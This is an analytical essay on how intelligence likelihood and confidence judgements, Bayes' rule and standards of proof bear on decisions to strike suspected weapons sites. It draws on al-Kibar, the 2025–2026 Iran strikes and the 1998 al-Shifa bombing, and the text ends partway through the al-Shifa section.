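# Standards of evidence for striking suspected weapons sites

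## Intelligence judgements and standards of evidence

Governments have several times bombed sites where they suspected another state of secretly working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998. Analysts can seldom tell leaders for certain that a site serves a weapons programme; usually they can say at most that it probably does. A mistaken strike kills people for nothing and may start a war, but if the suspicion is correct, leaders who wait may later face an adversary who already has the weapon. Leaders therefore need some idea of how good the evidence must be before they may act on it.

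In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush about a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) quotes Hayden's later account of the briefing. He had no real doubt about the reactor's purpose: "This is part of a Syrian weapons program. Of course it is." But he could find no reprocessing plant, which Syria would have needed to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and no work on a warhead, so he gave Bush the judgement "with low confidence". Bush decided against a strike, and Israel bombed the reactor later that year.

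### The vocabulary of proof and error

The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence for a claim must be before someone may act on it. The *burden of proof* determines who must supply that evidence, and therefore who loses if nobody can. For example, a government may have to show that a factory makes nerve agent, or the factory's owners may have to show that it does not. Proving absence is very hard, so where the burden falls often decides the outcome. Both concepts differ from the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting should do less harm than holding back, which depends on the stakes as well as the evidence.

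A *false positive* is treating a harmless site as a weapons site, and a *false negative* is treating a weapons site as harmless. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but with the evidence it has, a government can make one rarer only by making the other more common.

Much of the evidence consists of *signatures*, which are observable traits, such as a chemical trace or a power line, that analysts take to indicate a certain activity. A signature is weak evidence if other activities also produce it. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. The problem is worst with *dual-use* equipment and materials, which have both civilian and military uses. A pesticide plant, for instance, contains much of what a nerve-agent plant would need.

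A *pre-emptive strike* aims to stop an attack that the striking state believes is about to happen. A *preventive strike* aims at a capability that an adversary might use later. Strikes on weapons sites are mostly preventive, since an unfinished reactor poses no immediate threat. Politicians blur this distinction. The Bush administration called its 2003 invasion of Iraq pre-emptive, though its stated purpose was to keep Saddam Hussein from obtaining nuclear weapons. Bush was stricter about al-Kibar. According to Hayden, he said that his pre-emption policy required an imminent threat, which a low-confidence judgement could hardly establish.

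### From collection to decision

Agencies collect satellite images, intercepted messages, physical samples and reports from human sources. Analysts compare these, look for other explanations and write an assessment. Editors and senior officials reduce the assessment to a few key judgements, and a briefer presents those to the leader, who decides after also hearing from soldiers, diplomats and lawyers. In the United States, the agencies make no policy recommendations, according to the government page *IC Analytic Standards* ("IC" stands for intelligence community, the collective name for those agencies). A former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, the main daily intelligence summary for the White House, defends this boundary in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* (2026), arguing that finished intelligence is an assessment, which policymakers may dismiss.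 One consequence is that the leader sets the standard of proof, often after seeing only a summary of evidence that the analysts know best.

### Likelihood

A summary has to express uncertainty in very few words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets rules for this in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress required such rules in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. ODNI issued the first version in 2007 and the current text, since amended, in January 2015. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023. In July 2026, ODNI still listed the directive in its official *Intelligence Community Directives*, with a notice that all such policies were under review.

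The directive gives seven bands of *likelihood*, meaning how probable analysts think a claim is:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

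The scale excludes 0 and 100 per cent. Its bands vary considerably in width, and "likely" is one of the widest. If analysts are well calibrated, claims at the bottom of that band are false 45 per cent of the time, and claims at the top 20 per cent. A leader deciding whether to bomb a building would want to know where in the band a claim falls.

It is not clear how much analysts use the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used it, though this is one person's recollection. The article proposes four broader bands instead. These may well suit everyday reporting, but they would worsen the problem with "likely" when governments are considering a strike.

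### Confidence

*Analytic confidence* is analysts' assessment of how sound the basis for their judgement is. It can vary independently of the likelihood they assign. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 50 per cent chance may have excellent polls showing a tied race, or may know nothing about the race. The forecaster should expect a day's reading to change the estimate substantially only in the second case.

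ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For a hypothetical site, they might write, "The building probably houses centrifuges. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one defector and on the government's past behaviour." Their best estimate might be 65 per cent, but one good photograph could change it to 20 or 95 per cent.

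The meanings of the confidence levels "high", "moderate" and "low" are less settled than the official terms suggest. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, complained in a paper written in 2019 that the directive had never defined them. All the agencies looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also counted assumptions, or considered the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception. As a guide, the university gives two invented warnings. It considers it plausible to say with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade.

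Hayden's briefing comes very close to the nonsensical one, but Friedman and Zeckhauser treat it as coherent. On their definition it is, since a person can be sure of something mostly because of what he believed beforehand. A doctor may tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a rare disease simply because hardly anybody has it. After a long series of negative tests, the doctor would be just as sure, on a much better basis. Near-certainty with low confidence makes sense if confidence means how much of a judgement comes from evidence about the case in hand, but not if it means how firmly the analyst holds the view. A leader who hears "low confidence" should ask which the briefer means.

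Friedman and Zeckhauser would go further and split confidence into three questions: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the judgement would be likely to change with more time and collection. The search for Osama bin Laden shows why it is useful to ask about disagreement. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60 per cent. When President Obama asked why, Morell explained that his experience with the Iraqi weapons estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, a reason that an average of the two figures would have hidden.

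To test whether officials could use these distinctions, the researchers gave three hypothetical decisions, including a hostage rescue and a drone strike, to 223 students at the National War College, mostly mid-career American officers and civilian security officials. They varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points and each aspect of confidence separately. Probability, disagreement and the prospect of new information all affected respondents' support for action; the effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance. The prospect of new information affected respondents' willingness to wait twice as much as it affected any other answer. The results suggest that reporting only "moderate confidence" leaves out information that officials would use, although a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real decision.

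### How far to trust the numbers

All of this assumes that officials who are 90 per cent sure are right about nine times in ten. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this assumption on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 63,000 estimates of whether statements were true. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true about 57 per cent of the time. Those they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

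The officials also tended to overestimate the probability that a statement was true. Friedman asked some of them a question and others its reverse, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average probabilities for each pair should add up to 100 per cent, but they came to 110 overall and exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, which is worrying when they have to judge a report that a factory makes weapons.

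These were quick survey answers. Intelligence agencies take more care, but the record of their real judgements is mixed. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that were, if anything, too cautious, and another of 199 American judgements on nuclear proliferation that began overconfident and improved over time. So it would be wrong to mark every official estimate of 90 down to 57. The survey is better evidence about the people who receive the estimates, who often have to react quickly. Even about two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence measurably improved officials' estimates.

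### Bayes' rule

One protection against this bias is to ask, for every piece of evidence, how probable it would be if the suspicion were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, builds that question in. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

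The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are those after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A good starting point for the prior is the *base rate*. For weapons sites, this is the share of comparable suspected sites that turn out to be real.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives a medical example in which 20 of 100 patients are sick. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick patients and 30 per cent of the healthy ones, so 18 sick patients and 24 healthy ones test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 43 per cent chance of being sick, and is still more likely to be healthy even though the test detects most sick patients. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives the same result, posterior odds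 of 3:4. If only one patient in 100 were sick, a positive test would leave the chance of illness at about 3 per cent.

Bayes' rule takes only simple arithmetic, but the inputs are hard to find for a suspected weapons site because comparable sites are few and nobody has checked hundreds of innocent factories for the same evidence. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, CIA researchers who tried the method on three international problems acknowledged many limitations and found their results least satisfying for the Middle East, the most complex of the three. Even with rough inputs, the rule can help analysts avoid the common mistake of treating a trace as strong evidence just because it is almost always present at weapons plants. Such a trace proves very little if it is also common at ordinary plants.

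### Why courtroom standards fit badly

Bayes' rule gives a probability and leaves open how high it must be. The obvious place to look for an answer is the law. American courts use a ladder of standards that rises with what the accused stands to lose:

- *Reasonable suspicion* lets a police officer stop and question someone. It takes specific facts, but far less than proof.
- *Preponderance of the evidence*, the usual rule in civil suits, means more likely than not.
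- *Clear and convincing evidence* means highly probable. Courts require it, for example, before committing a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will.
- *Proof beyond reasonable doubt* is the rule for criminal conviction, and judges generally decline to put a number on it.

There is something to learn from the ladder. Its upper rungs ask for more proof where a mistake does more harm, and a criminal trial tests more than probability. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, the exclusion of hearsay guards the reliability of the evidence, and the need for a unanimous jury limits the disagreement that a conviction can survive. But these standards depend on the courtroom around them, and most of it is missing when a government weighs a strike. (International law makes its own demands on a state that uses force.)

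In a trial, the defence sees the evidence, cross-examines the witnesses and calls its own. The owners of a suspected factory may not know they have been accused. If they do know, they cannot question a secret source, and their government may have reasons to lie or bluff even when the factory is harmless. ODNI tries to make up for the lack of a defence by requiring analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to tell readers about serious disagreements. That helps, but an analyst who argues that the factory is harmless still works for the accuser and has only the accuser's evidence.

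There is no neutral judge of the evidence for a strike. The same government collects the evidence, decides whether it is good enough, and carries out the bombing, which no court can undo afterwards.

The other difficulty is that a government in doubt about a weapons site may lose the chance to act if it waits. A criminal court in doubt acquits, and the law accepts that some guilty people will go free. When officials first told Obama about the Abbottabad compound in autumn 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 they had run out of useful ways to get it, and every further week gave the occupants another chance to notice the surveillance or move away, so he ordered the raid. The reactor at al-Kibar was years from producing material for a weapon, so Bush had time to keep watching. Friedman and Zeckhauser judge that analysts had better evidence about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad,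 and were surer of their conclusions. The comparison is not exact, because a raid on one house is a smaller act than an air strike on another state's reactor. Still, strength of proof alone cannot explain why the stronger case led to waiting and the weaker one to a raid.

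## What has to be proved: the site, its purpose and the timing

Part of the explanation is that Bush had to weigh several claims about al-Kibar at once, and the evidence was excellent for some of them and thin for others. "This is a weapons site" sounds like a single statement, but a leader who is thinking of bombing the place needs answers to five questions:

- *What is the site?* A large building in the desert may be a reactor, a power station or a warehouse.
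- *What is it for?* A reactor can make electricity, medical isotopes or plutonium for bombs.
- *Who controls it?* The host government may be building it for itself or for somebody else.
- *How soon does it become dangerous?* If the answer is years, there is time to try something other than force.
- *Would a strike help?* Bombs may miss the important part, or destroy a plant that its owners can rebuild within months.

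A government can be right about the site, its purpose, its owner and the timing, and still gain nothing by bombing it.

### How the claims combine

Suppose analysts are 95 per cent sure that a building is a reactor. If it is, they see a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants plutonium for weapons. If that is also true, they see an 80 per cent chance that the reactor will start up before diplomacy can stop it. (The figures are invented.) A briefer could honestly call every one of these claims likely. The chance that all three are true is:

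0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.456

The chance that the whole account is right is about 46 per cent, so at least one part of it is probably wrong. If there is also a 90 per cent chance that the host government controls the reactor, and a 70 per cent chance that bombing it would set the programme back by more than a few months, the chance that every part is right falls to 29 per cent.

Each factor has to be conditional, which means that analysts estimate it on the assumption that the claims before it are true. For three claims A, B and C, the rule is:

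P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Ignoring the conditions can make a case look weaker or stronger than it is. In the example, the overall chance that the building will make plutonium for weapons is 57 per cent, because a building that is not a reactor will make none. An analyst who multiplied 95 per cent by 57 per cent would deduct the doubt about the reactor twice. Analysts can also exaggerate the chance that a secret reactor is nearly ready if they take their completion date from ordinary reactors. People who build in secret cannot buy parts openly, so they probably work more slowly.

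Someone who would rather do nothing can also misuse multiplication by splitting the case for a strike into many claims. Ten claims that are each 90 per cent likely, given the ones before, have a joint probability of only 35 per cent, so almost any case can be made to look weak this way. Counting only the claims whose falsity would change the decision helps prevent this. Sometimes probabilities should be added instead. If a reactor in Syria might supply bombs to Syria or to North Korea, and a leader would destroy it in either case, he should add those two probabilities before multiplying.

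### Identifying the reactor at al-Kibar

American agencies collected hints about Syria for years before they knew where to look, according to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a session officials held for reporters seven months after the Israeli strike. The agencies traced contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians back to about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, and in 2005 they learned roughly which part of eastern Syria was involved. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large building near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete, and they could see no heavy electrical supply, large ventilation system or cooling, so they could not tell what it was.

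*Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (Brookings, 2013) recounts that in April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, came to the White House and told Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, that Syria was finishing a secret reactor. Zenko, who interviewed senior members of the administration, writes in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* that the Israelis supplied dozens of colour photographs from inside and outside the building, going back to before 2003. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, then asked Bush to bomb the reactor.

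Photographs from a government that wants a strike need checking. American analysts found that the windows, doors and ducts in the pictures matched those in their own satellite images. The interior pictures showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and a pattern of tubes for control rods and fuel very like the one at Yongbyon, the North Korean reactor that had produced plutonium for the country's bombs. Pictures from early in construction showed that the building also had Yongbyon's outline, which the Syrians later hid behind thin walls and a false roof. This was good evidence that the photographs were genuine, but it could not show whether the Israelis had held any back.

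In the spring of 2007 workers also laid pipes to the river for a massive cooling system. In a speech the following year, which Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) reproduces, Hayden said the pipes would have left little doubt even without the photographs. He also said his analysts had tested other explanations by listing everything inconsistent with each. They considered a water-treatment works and a conventional power station, but the site had no turbines or fuel stores. They found the reactor explanation the hardest to refute.

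### Two red teams

The mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was still a fresh memory, and Bush told his intelligence chiefs that they had to be secret and sure. They therefore gave the intelligence on al-Kibar to two *red teams*, separate groups that test a judgement or argue against it. According to Zenko, neither team had seen the material before, and the two had opposite instructions.

One team had to prove that the building was a reactor. This team was a single private-sector analyst with a top-secret clearance and a reputation for tracking nuclear programmes. Officials handed over the pictures without saying where the building was, and within a few days the analyst told them it was a North Korean reactor. Hayden told the other team, made up of senior CIA weapons analysts, to prove that it was something else. They spent a week considering chemical weapons, missiles and even a vanity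 project for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. They had particular trouble with the interior photographs. Their best alternative was that Assad had built a fake reactor, perhaps because he wanted somebody to bomb it.

How much a red team's failure proves depends on how likely the team was to succeed if the main judgement was wrong. Specialists with full access and a direct order to find another explanation would probably have found one if the building had been a missile factory, so their failure was strong evidence for a reactor. The private analyst's "yes" would have been weak evidence by itself, because the analyst's task was to prove that the building was a reactor. It deserves some weight because the analyst recognised a North Korean design without knowing that the building was in a country with North Korean nuclear contacts.

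Photographs cannot distinguish a real reactor from a good enough replica, so the likelihood ratio between the two is about one. The only reason to dismiss the replica is that hardly any ruler would build one, which is a judgement about prior odds.

Hayden recalls in his memoir, which Zenko quotes, that he also asked for a case that the reactor was not meant to make plutonium for a weapon. The exercise settled much less on that question. Both teams worked from the same files, so they could not find a plant that nobody had photographed, and they found no more trace of a reprocessing plant or a warhead than the analysts had.

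### Bush's refusal and Israel's strike

Hayden told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Koreans had helped to build this reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

The officials who spoke to reporters in 2008 insisted that "low" described the amount of evidence, not how sure they were. They believed that the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. The journalist Bob Woodward reported, however, that Hayden stressed the low confidence to discourage a strike, because he thought the intelligence was too weak to support one. Bush afterwards told Olmert that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". The agencies had told him that they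 believed it was one, but they could not show that it was.

The confidence level may not have decided the matter. Zenko writes that Bush worried most about the damage to American interests if he attacked another Muslim country. Brookings puts more weight on the agencies' unwillingness, after Iraq, to support another major military operation based mainly on intelligence. On either account, doubt about whether the site was a reactor played no part in the decision.

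Hayden's analysts had also asked who would own the plutonium. North Korea had promised to shut down Yongbyon and might have been building itself a replacement abroad. The analysts examined this possibility closely but concluded that the reactor was for Syria and that North Korea was helping for money. If they had concluded that the reactor was for North Korea, which was then in talks about its own programme, putting pressure on that country would have been a more obvious remedy than bombing Syria.

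The best time to strike the reactor would end when it started, because bombing a reactor that has been running can scatter radioactive material across the surrounding area. Syria would still have been years away from a bomb at that point. Workers finished the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007, and the reactor could have started at any moment after that, although the officials expected weeks or months of tests first.

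Bush's advisers looked for other ways to stop the reactor from starting. The CIA's deputy director, Stephen Kappes, said that sabotage would probably fail. Vice-President Dick Cheney argued for an air strike and found no support. Bush decided to expose the reactor at the United Nations and press Syria to dismantle it. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, and it did not wait or ask for American approval. Its jets destroyed the building early on 6 September 2007. The Americans kept quiet for months afterwards because they feared that publicity would push Assad to retaliate. Assad did not retaliate, but the fear of publicity meant that whether a strike would help depended partly on how the attackers behaved afterwards.

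### Whether a reactor proves its own purpose

Critics thought the agencies had been absurdly cautious. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Cloak and stagger* (May 2008) called the low-confidence judgement bizarre and blamed it on the agencies' embarrassment over Iraq. The reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. Its builders had copied a plant that made plutonium for bombs, chosen a remote canyon and disguised the building's shape. A government would hardly accept that much expense and risk for anything except weapons. On this view, identifying the site as a reactor almost settles its purpose, so the 60 per cent in the invented example should be more like 95, which raises the combined probability of the three claims from 46 to 72 per cent.

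The agencies could reply that a reactor is no use for bombs without a reprocessing plant. The reactor at Yongbyon has one next to it. When a reporter pointed out that there was none near al-Kibar, one of the officials agreed that the project made no sense without one. Analysts had also found no source of fuel and no work on a warhead.

Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of nuclear proliferation, could not see why this had reassured anybody. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), he asked what would follow if the agencies did not know where the other plants were. Bayes' rule gives a rough answer. If analysts start out 80 per cent sure of a weapons programme (odds of 4:1) and assume that such a programme would already have a reprocessing plant, the effect of not finding one depends on how likely they were to find it. If they would find the plant nine times in ten, not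 finding it multiplies the odds by 0.1 and lowers the probability to 29 per cent. If they would find a well-hidden plant only three times in ten, the odds are multiplied by 0.7 and the probability is still 74 per cent. In fact, Syria did not need the plant until it had spent fuel to reprocess, so the plant's absence is even weaker evidence against a weapons programme.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The critics had the better case on the reactor's purpose, but the agencies were right that they had not found a programme able to turn its plutonium into a bomb. That matters a great deal to a leader who wants to know how much time he has.

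### What the inspectors concluded

Syria blew up the remains of the reactor in October 2007, buried them and put a new building on top. In June 2008 it allowed a single visit by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested that these came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* records that in May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. It based this on the building's dimensions, the layout and pumping equipment, the uranium, and the fact that Syria's own explanation did not fit.

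The inspectors learned much more after Assad's fall in December 2024. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new government wrote to the IAEA in July 2026 about a hidden store of nuclear material. On 1 September the agency confirmed to its member states that Syria had been building a reactor at al-Kibar. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the inspectors had verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and had established that Syria made the reactor's fuel on its own territory.

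So Syria did have a fuel plant, which American analysts had looked for and not found. The evidence on reprocessing is less clear. The IAEA connected one further location with "planned reprocessing activities" (Associated Press, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026), but that does not show that a reprocessing plant was built. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, complained that the full extent of the reprocessing project was still unknown (Zappei and Colborne, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the reactor would have been very efficient at producing material for weapons. He also said that "intentions cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

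These findings support Lewis's suspicion that the missing plants were a poor reason for comfort. They do not show that Hayden should have reported higher confidence in 2007, because he did not have the evidence inspectors obtained nineteen years later.

### Iran in June 2025

The agencies had faced a similar problem over Iran a few months before the Syria briefing. In December 2007 they announced with high confidence that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapon program" in 2003. A footnote defined the programme as warhead design and secret enrichment, which left out Iran's missiles and the enrichment it was openly continuing. Many readers took the announcement to mean that the danger had passed, and the Director of National Intelligence later admitted that he had misjudged how to release it. The same uncertainty about what counts as a weapons programme arose again in 2025, this time when a strike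 was in prospect.

Nobody disputed what the main Iranian sites were, because Iran had declared its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow to the IAEA. The argument was over purpose and timing. On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, Gabbard (2025) also warned that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that a weakening taboo on discussing such weapons had probably emboldened the officials who wanted them. People who quote her often leave this warning out.

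Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, similarly said that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. But his agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten bombs.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed that Iran was racing to build a weapon, and on 13 June Israel began bombing. TRT World reported that four people familiar with the American intelligence had told CNN that analysts still saw no bomb under construction and thought Iran would need at least two to three years to produce and deploy one. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of deadline. Enriching the uranium further would be quick, while building a warhead and fitting it to a missile would take far longer. A government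 will watch the enrichment if it wants to act while the uranium is still in known places, and the warhead if it is worried about being attacked with a finished weapon.

In both Syria and Iran, then, analysts had strong evidence that a state could make bomb material, or soon would, and little evidence of work on a bomb. Yet they believed that Syria's reactor was for weapons, though they could not prove it, and that Khamenei had not decided to build a weapon. Bush nevertheless held back from attacking the reactor, while President Donald Trump attacked Iran.

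Trump said of Gabbard's assessment, "I don't care what she said", and insisted that Iran was very close to a bomb. On 20 June Gabbard wrote on social media that the press had taken her testimony out of context and that she and Trump agreed. Two days later the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and a third site at Isfahan. Trump wrote to Congress that Iran had used the three sites for its "nuclear weapons development program", although, as TRT World noted, his spy agencies had said that no such programme existed. A president may overrule his analysts and may turn out to be right, but Trump stated as fact a claim that the agencies had rejected, and members of Congress could not tell from the letter that the judgement was his own.

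Whether bombing would help was a separate question. Israel's first strikes damaged Natanz but left Fordow, deep underground, intact, and only the United States had bombs that could reach it. After the American attack, Trump said the sites were obliterated, while a preliminary intelligence assessment, with many caveats, put the setback at a few months. Even when bombing reduces a programme's capacity, it can make the programme much harder to monitor. As Murphy reported in September 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and the IAEA could no longer say how much of the enriched uranium remained.

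### The case for war in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* reports that Trump repeatedly gave an "imminent threat" as his reason. On 4 March he told congressional leaders, "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon." Grossi had said the day before that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb.

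Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate on 18 March was even harder to reconcile with the president's claim. She wrote that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild its capability. Hall and Schneid (2026), in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*, report that she left this passage out when she read her statement aloud. When Senator Mark Warner suggested that she had omitted the parts that contradicted Trump, she said she had been short of time. In her spoken testimony, she said that Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Jewish Insider, 2026). The spoken version was more alarming, though the two are just about compatible, since Iran could have been repairing other things.

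For Trump to be right about the two weeks, Iran would have needed to recover its uranium, enrich it further in a plant that still worked, and have a warhead ready for it. Gabbard's written testimony is strong evidence that Iran had no such plant. Nobody outside Iran knew for certain where all the uranium was, so some doubt about it was reasonable, but that doubt is not evidence that Iran had the plant or the warhead.

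Senior officials contradicted one another in public. Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned the day before the hearing and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. When senators asked John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, whether the intelligence supported Kent, he answered, "The intelligence reflects the contrary", according to WABE's *US intel official says Iran's regime still intact*. Ratcliffe had access to secret material, so his answer deserves some weight. But it concerned the threat from Iran in general, which could include its missiles, and did not support the specific claim about a nuclear weapon within two weeks.

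Gabbard would not say whether Iran had been an imminent nuclear threat, telling the senators that only the president could determine that. She was partly right. Calling a threat imminent requires a forecast of when something will happen and a judgment about how long a country can safely wait, and that judgment is a leader's responsibility. But analysts can and routinely do estimate how many weeks Iran would need to enrich its uranium or finish a warhead. If they leave the forecast to the president too, only the person who wants to act will have assessed whether there is time to wait.

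### Acting on capability alone

Governments could avoid much of this argument if they acted on what a rival is able to do instead of trying to prove its intentions. The best reason for doing so is that capabilities are slow to build and often visible, whereas a leader can decide to make a bomb in one secret meeting. By the time analysts can prove that he has decided, the reactor may be running or the uranium may be hidden. At al-Kibar, a president who insisted on evidence of a reprocessing plant might have waited until the reactor started up, using fuel from a factory that his analysts had never found. Grossi would not judge the Assad government's intentions even with access to its records and ruins, so a leader with a few weeks to decide can hardly expect to do better.

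One objection to striking on the basis of capability alone is that too many sites would qualify. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium, and none of them has nuclear weapons. No government proposes to bomb them, because everyone who talks of acting on capability alone means the capability of a hostile state. The standard therefore still depends on intentions, but they are judged from a general opinion of the owner, which nobody has to support with evidence about the site.

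A rule based on capability also gives the attacker no point at which to stop. Bombing can destroy centrifuges without removing engineers' knowledge, and according to American reports from before the 2025 strikes, Iran already had the expertise to build a warhead eventually. A country with that expertise is still capable after every raid. Eight months after Trump declared the Iranian sites obliterated, he went to war over the same programme. An attack may even create the intention that was missing, if a leader who had kept his options open decides that only a nuclear weapon will protect him from another attack.

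How well a capability shows purpose depends on its other possible uses. Al-Kibar is close to the ideal case, because nobody could name a sensible civilian use for a hidden reactor of that design. An enrichment plant proves very little by itself, since most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium. Iran's stockpile falls between these cases. Power stations run on uranium enriched to about 4 per cent, so the 60 per cent material was not fuel for them. Iran may have wanted it for a bomb, as leverage in negotiations, or to shorten the path to a weapon it had not yet decided to build. The stockpile is good evidence that Iran wanted the option of a bomb. A government that thinks this justifies a strike can argue that openly, without claiming that Iran is two weeks from a bomb.

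## What physical evidence can show: the soil sample from al-Shifa

Photographs could identify the reactor at al-Kibar because a reactor has parts that nothing else has. But a factory that makes an ingredient of nerve gas can look just like one that makes worm tablets for cattle, and it may make both. To find out, an intelligence agency can try to get a physical sample, such as soil, dust or waste water, which seems harder to dispute than a defector's story. When the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, on 20 August 1998, its main evidence was a single soil sample whose contents no one has independently confirmed.

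### The strike and the reasons for it

On 7 August 1998 Osama bin Laden's al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. President Bill Clinton's advisers soon settled on cruise missile strikes, mainly against camps in Afghanistan where they expected bin Laden to meet his commanders. They also considered two sites in Sudan, where he had lived until 1996. One was a tannery they believed he owned, which Clinton took off the list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people there. The other was the al-Shifa factory. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004) explains that, according to intelligence reports, the factory was making an ingredient of nerve gas with bin Laden's money, and that destroying it would make him less likely to have the gas for a later attack.

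A CIA operative had collected soil near the al-Shifa factory, and a laboratory found EMPTA (O-ethyl methylphosphonothioic acid) in it. EMPTA forms near the end of one process for making VX, an extremely lethal nerve agent. Two days before the embassy bombings, White House counter-terrorism staff wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan". Officials also believed that al-Shifa belonged to the Military Industrial Corporation, Sudan's state arms maker, which bin Laden had helped to fund. They believed that al-Shifa's managers had dealt with Iraqis from Saddam Hussein's VX programme.

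Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, told Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, on 11 August that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. She called the link to bin Laden rather uncertain. The State Department's intelligence bureau had strong doubts about the evidence, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb first, ask questions later?* also mentions sceptics in the CIA and the Pentagon. Clinton's senior advisers nevertheless agreed on the strike. About 13 missiles hit the factory and killed the night watchman, according to Zill's *The Controversial U.S. Retaliatory Missile Strikes*.

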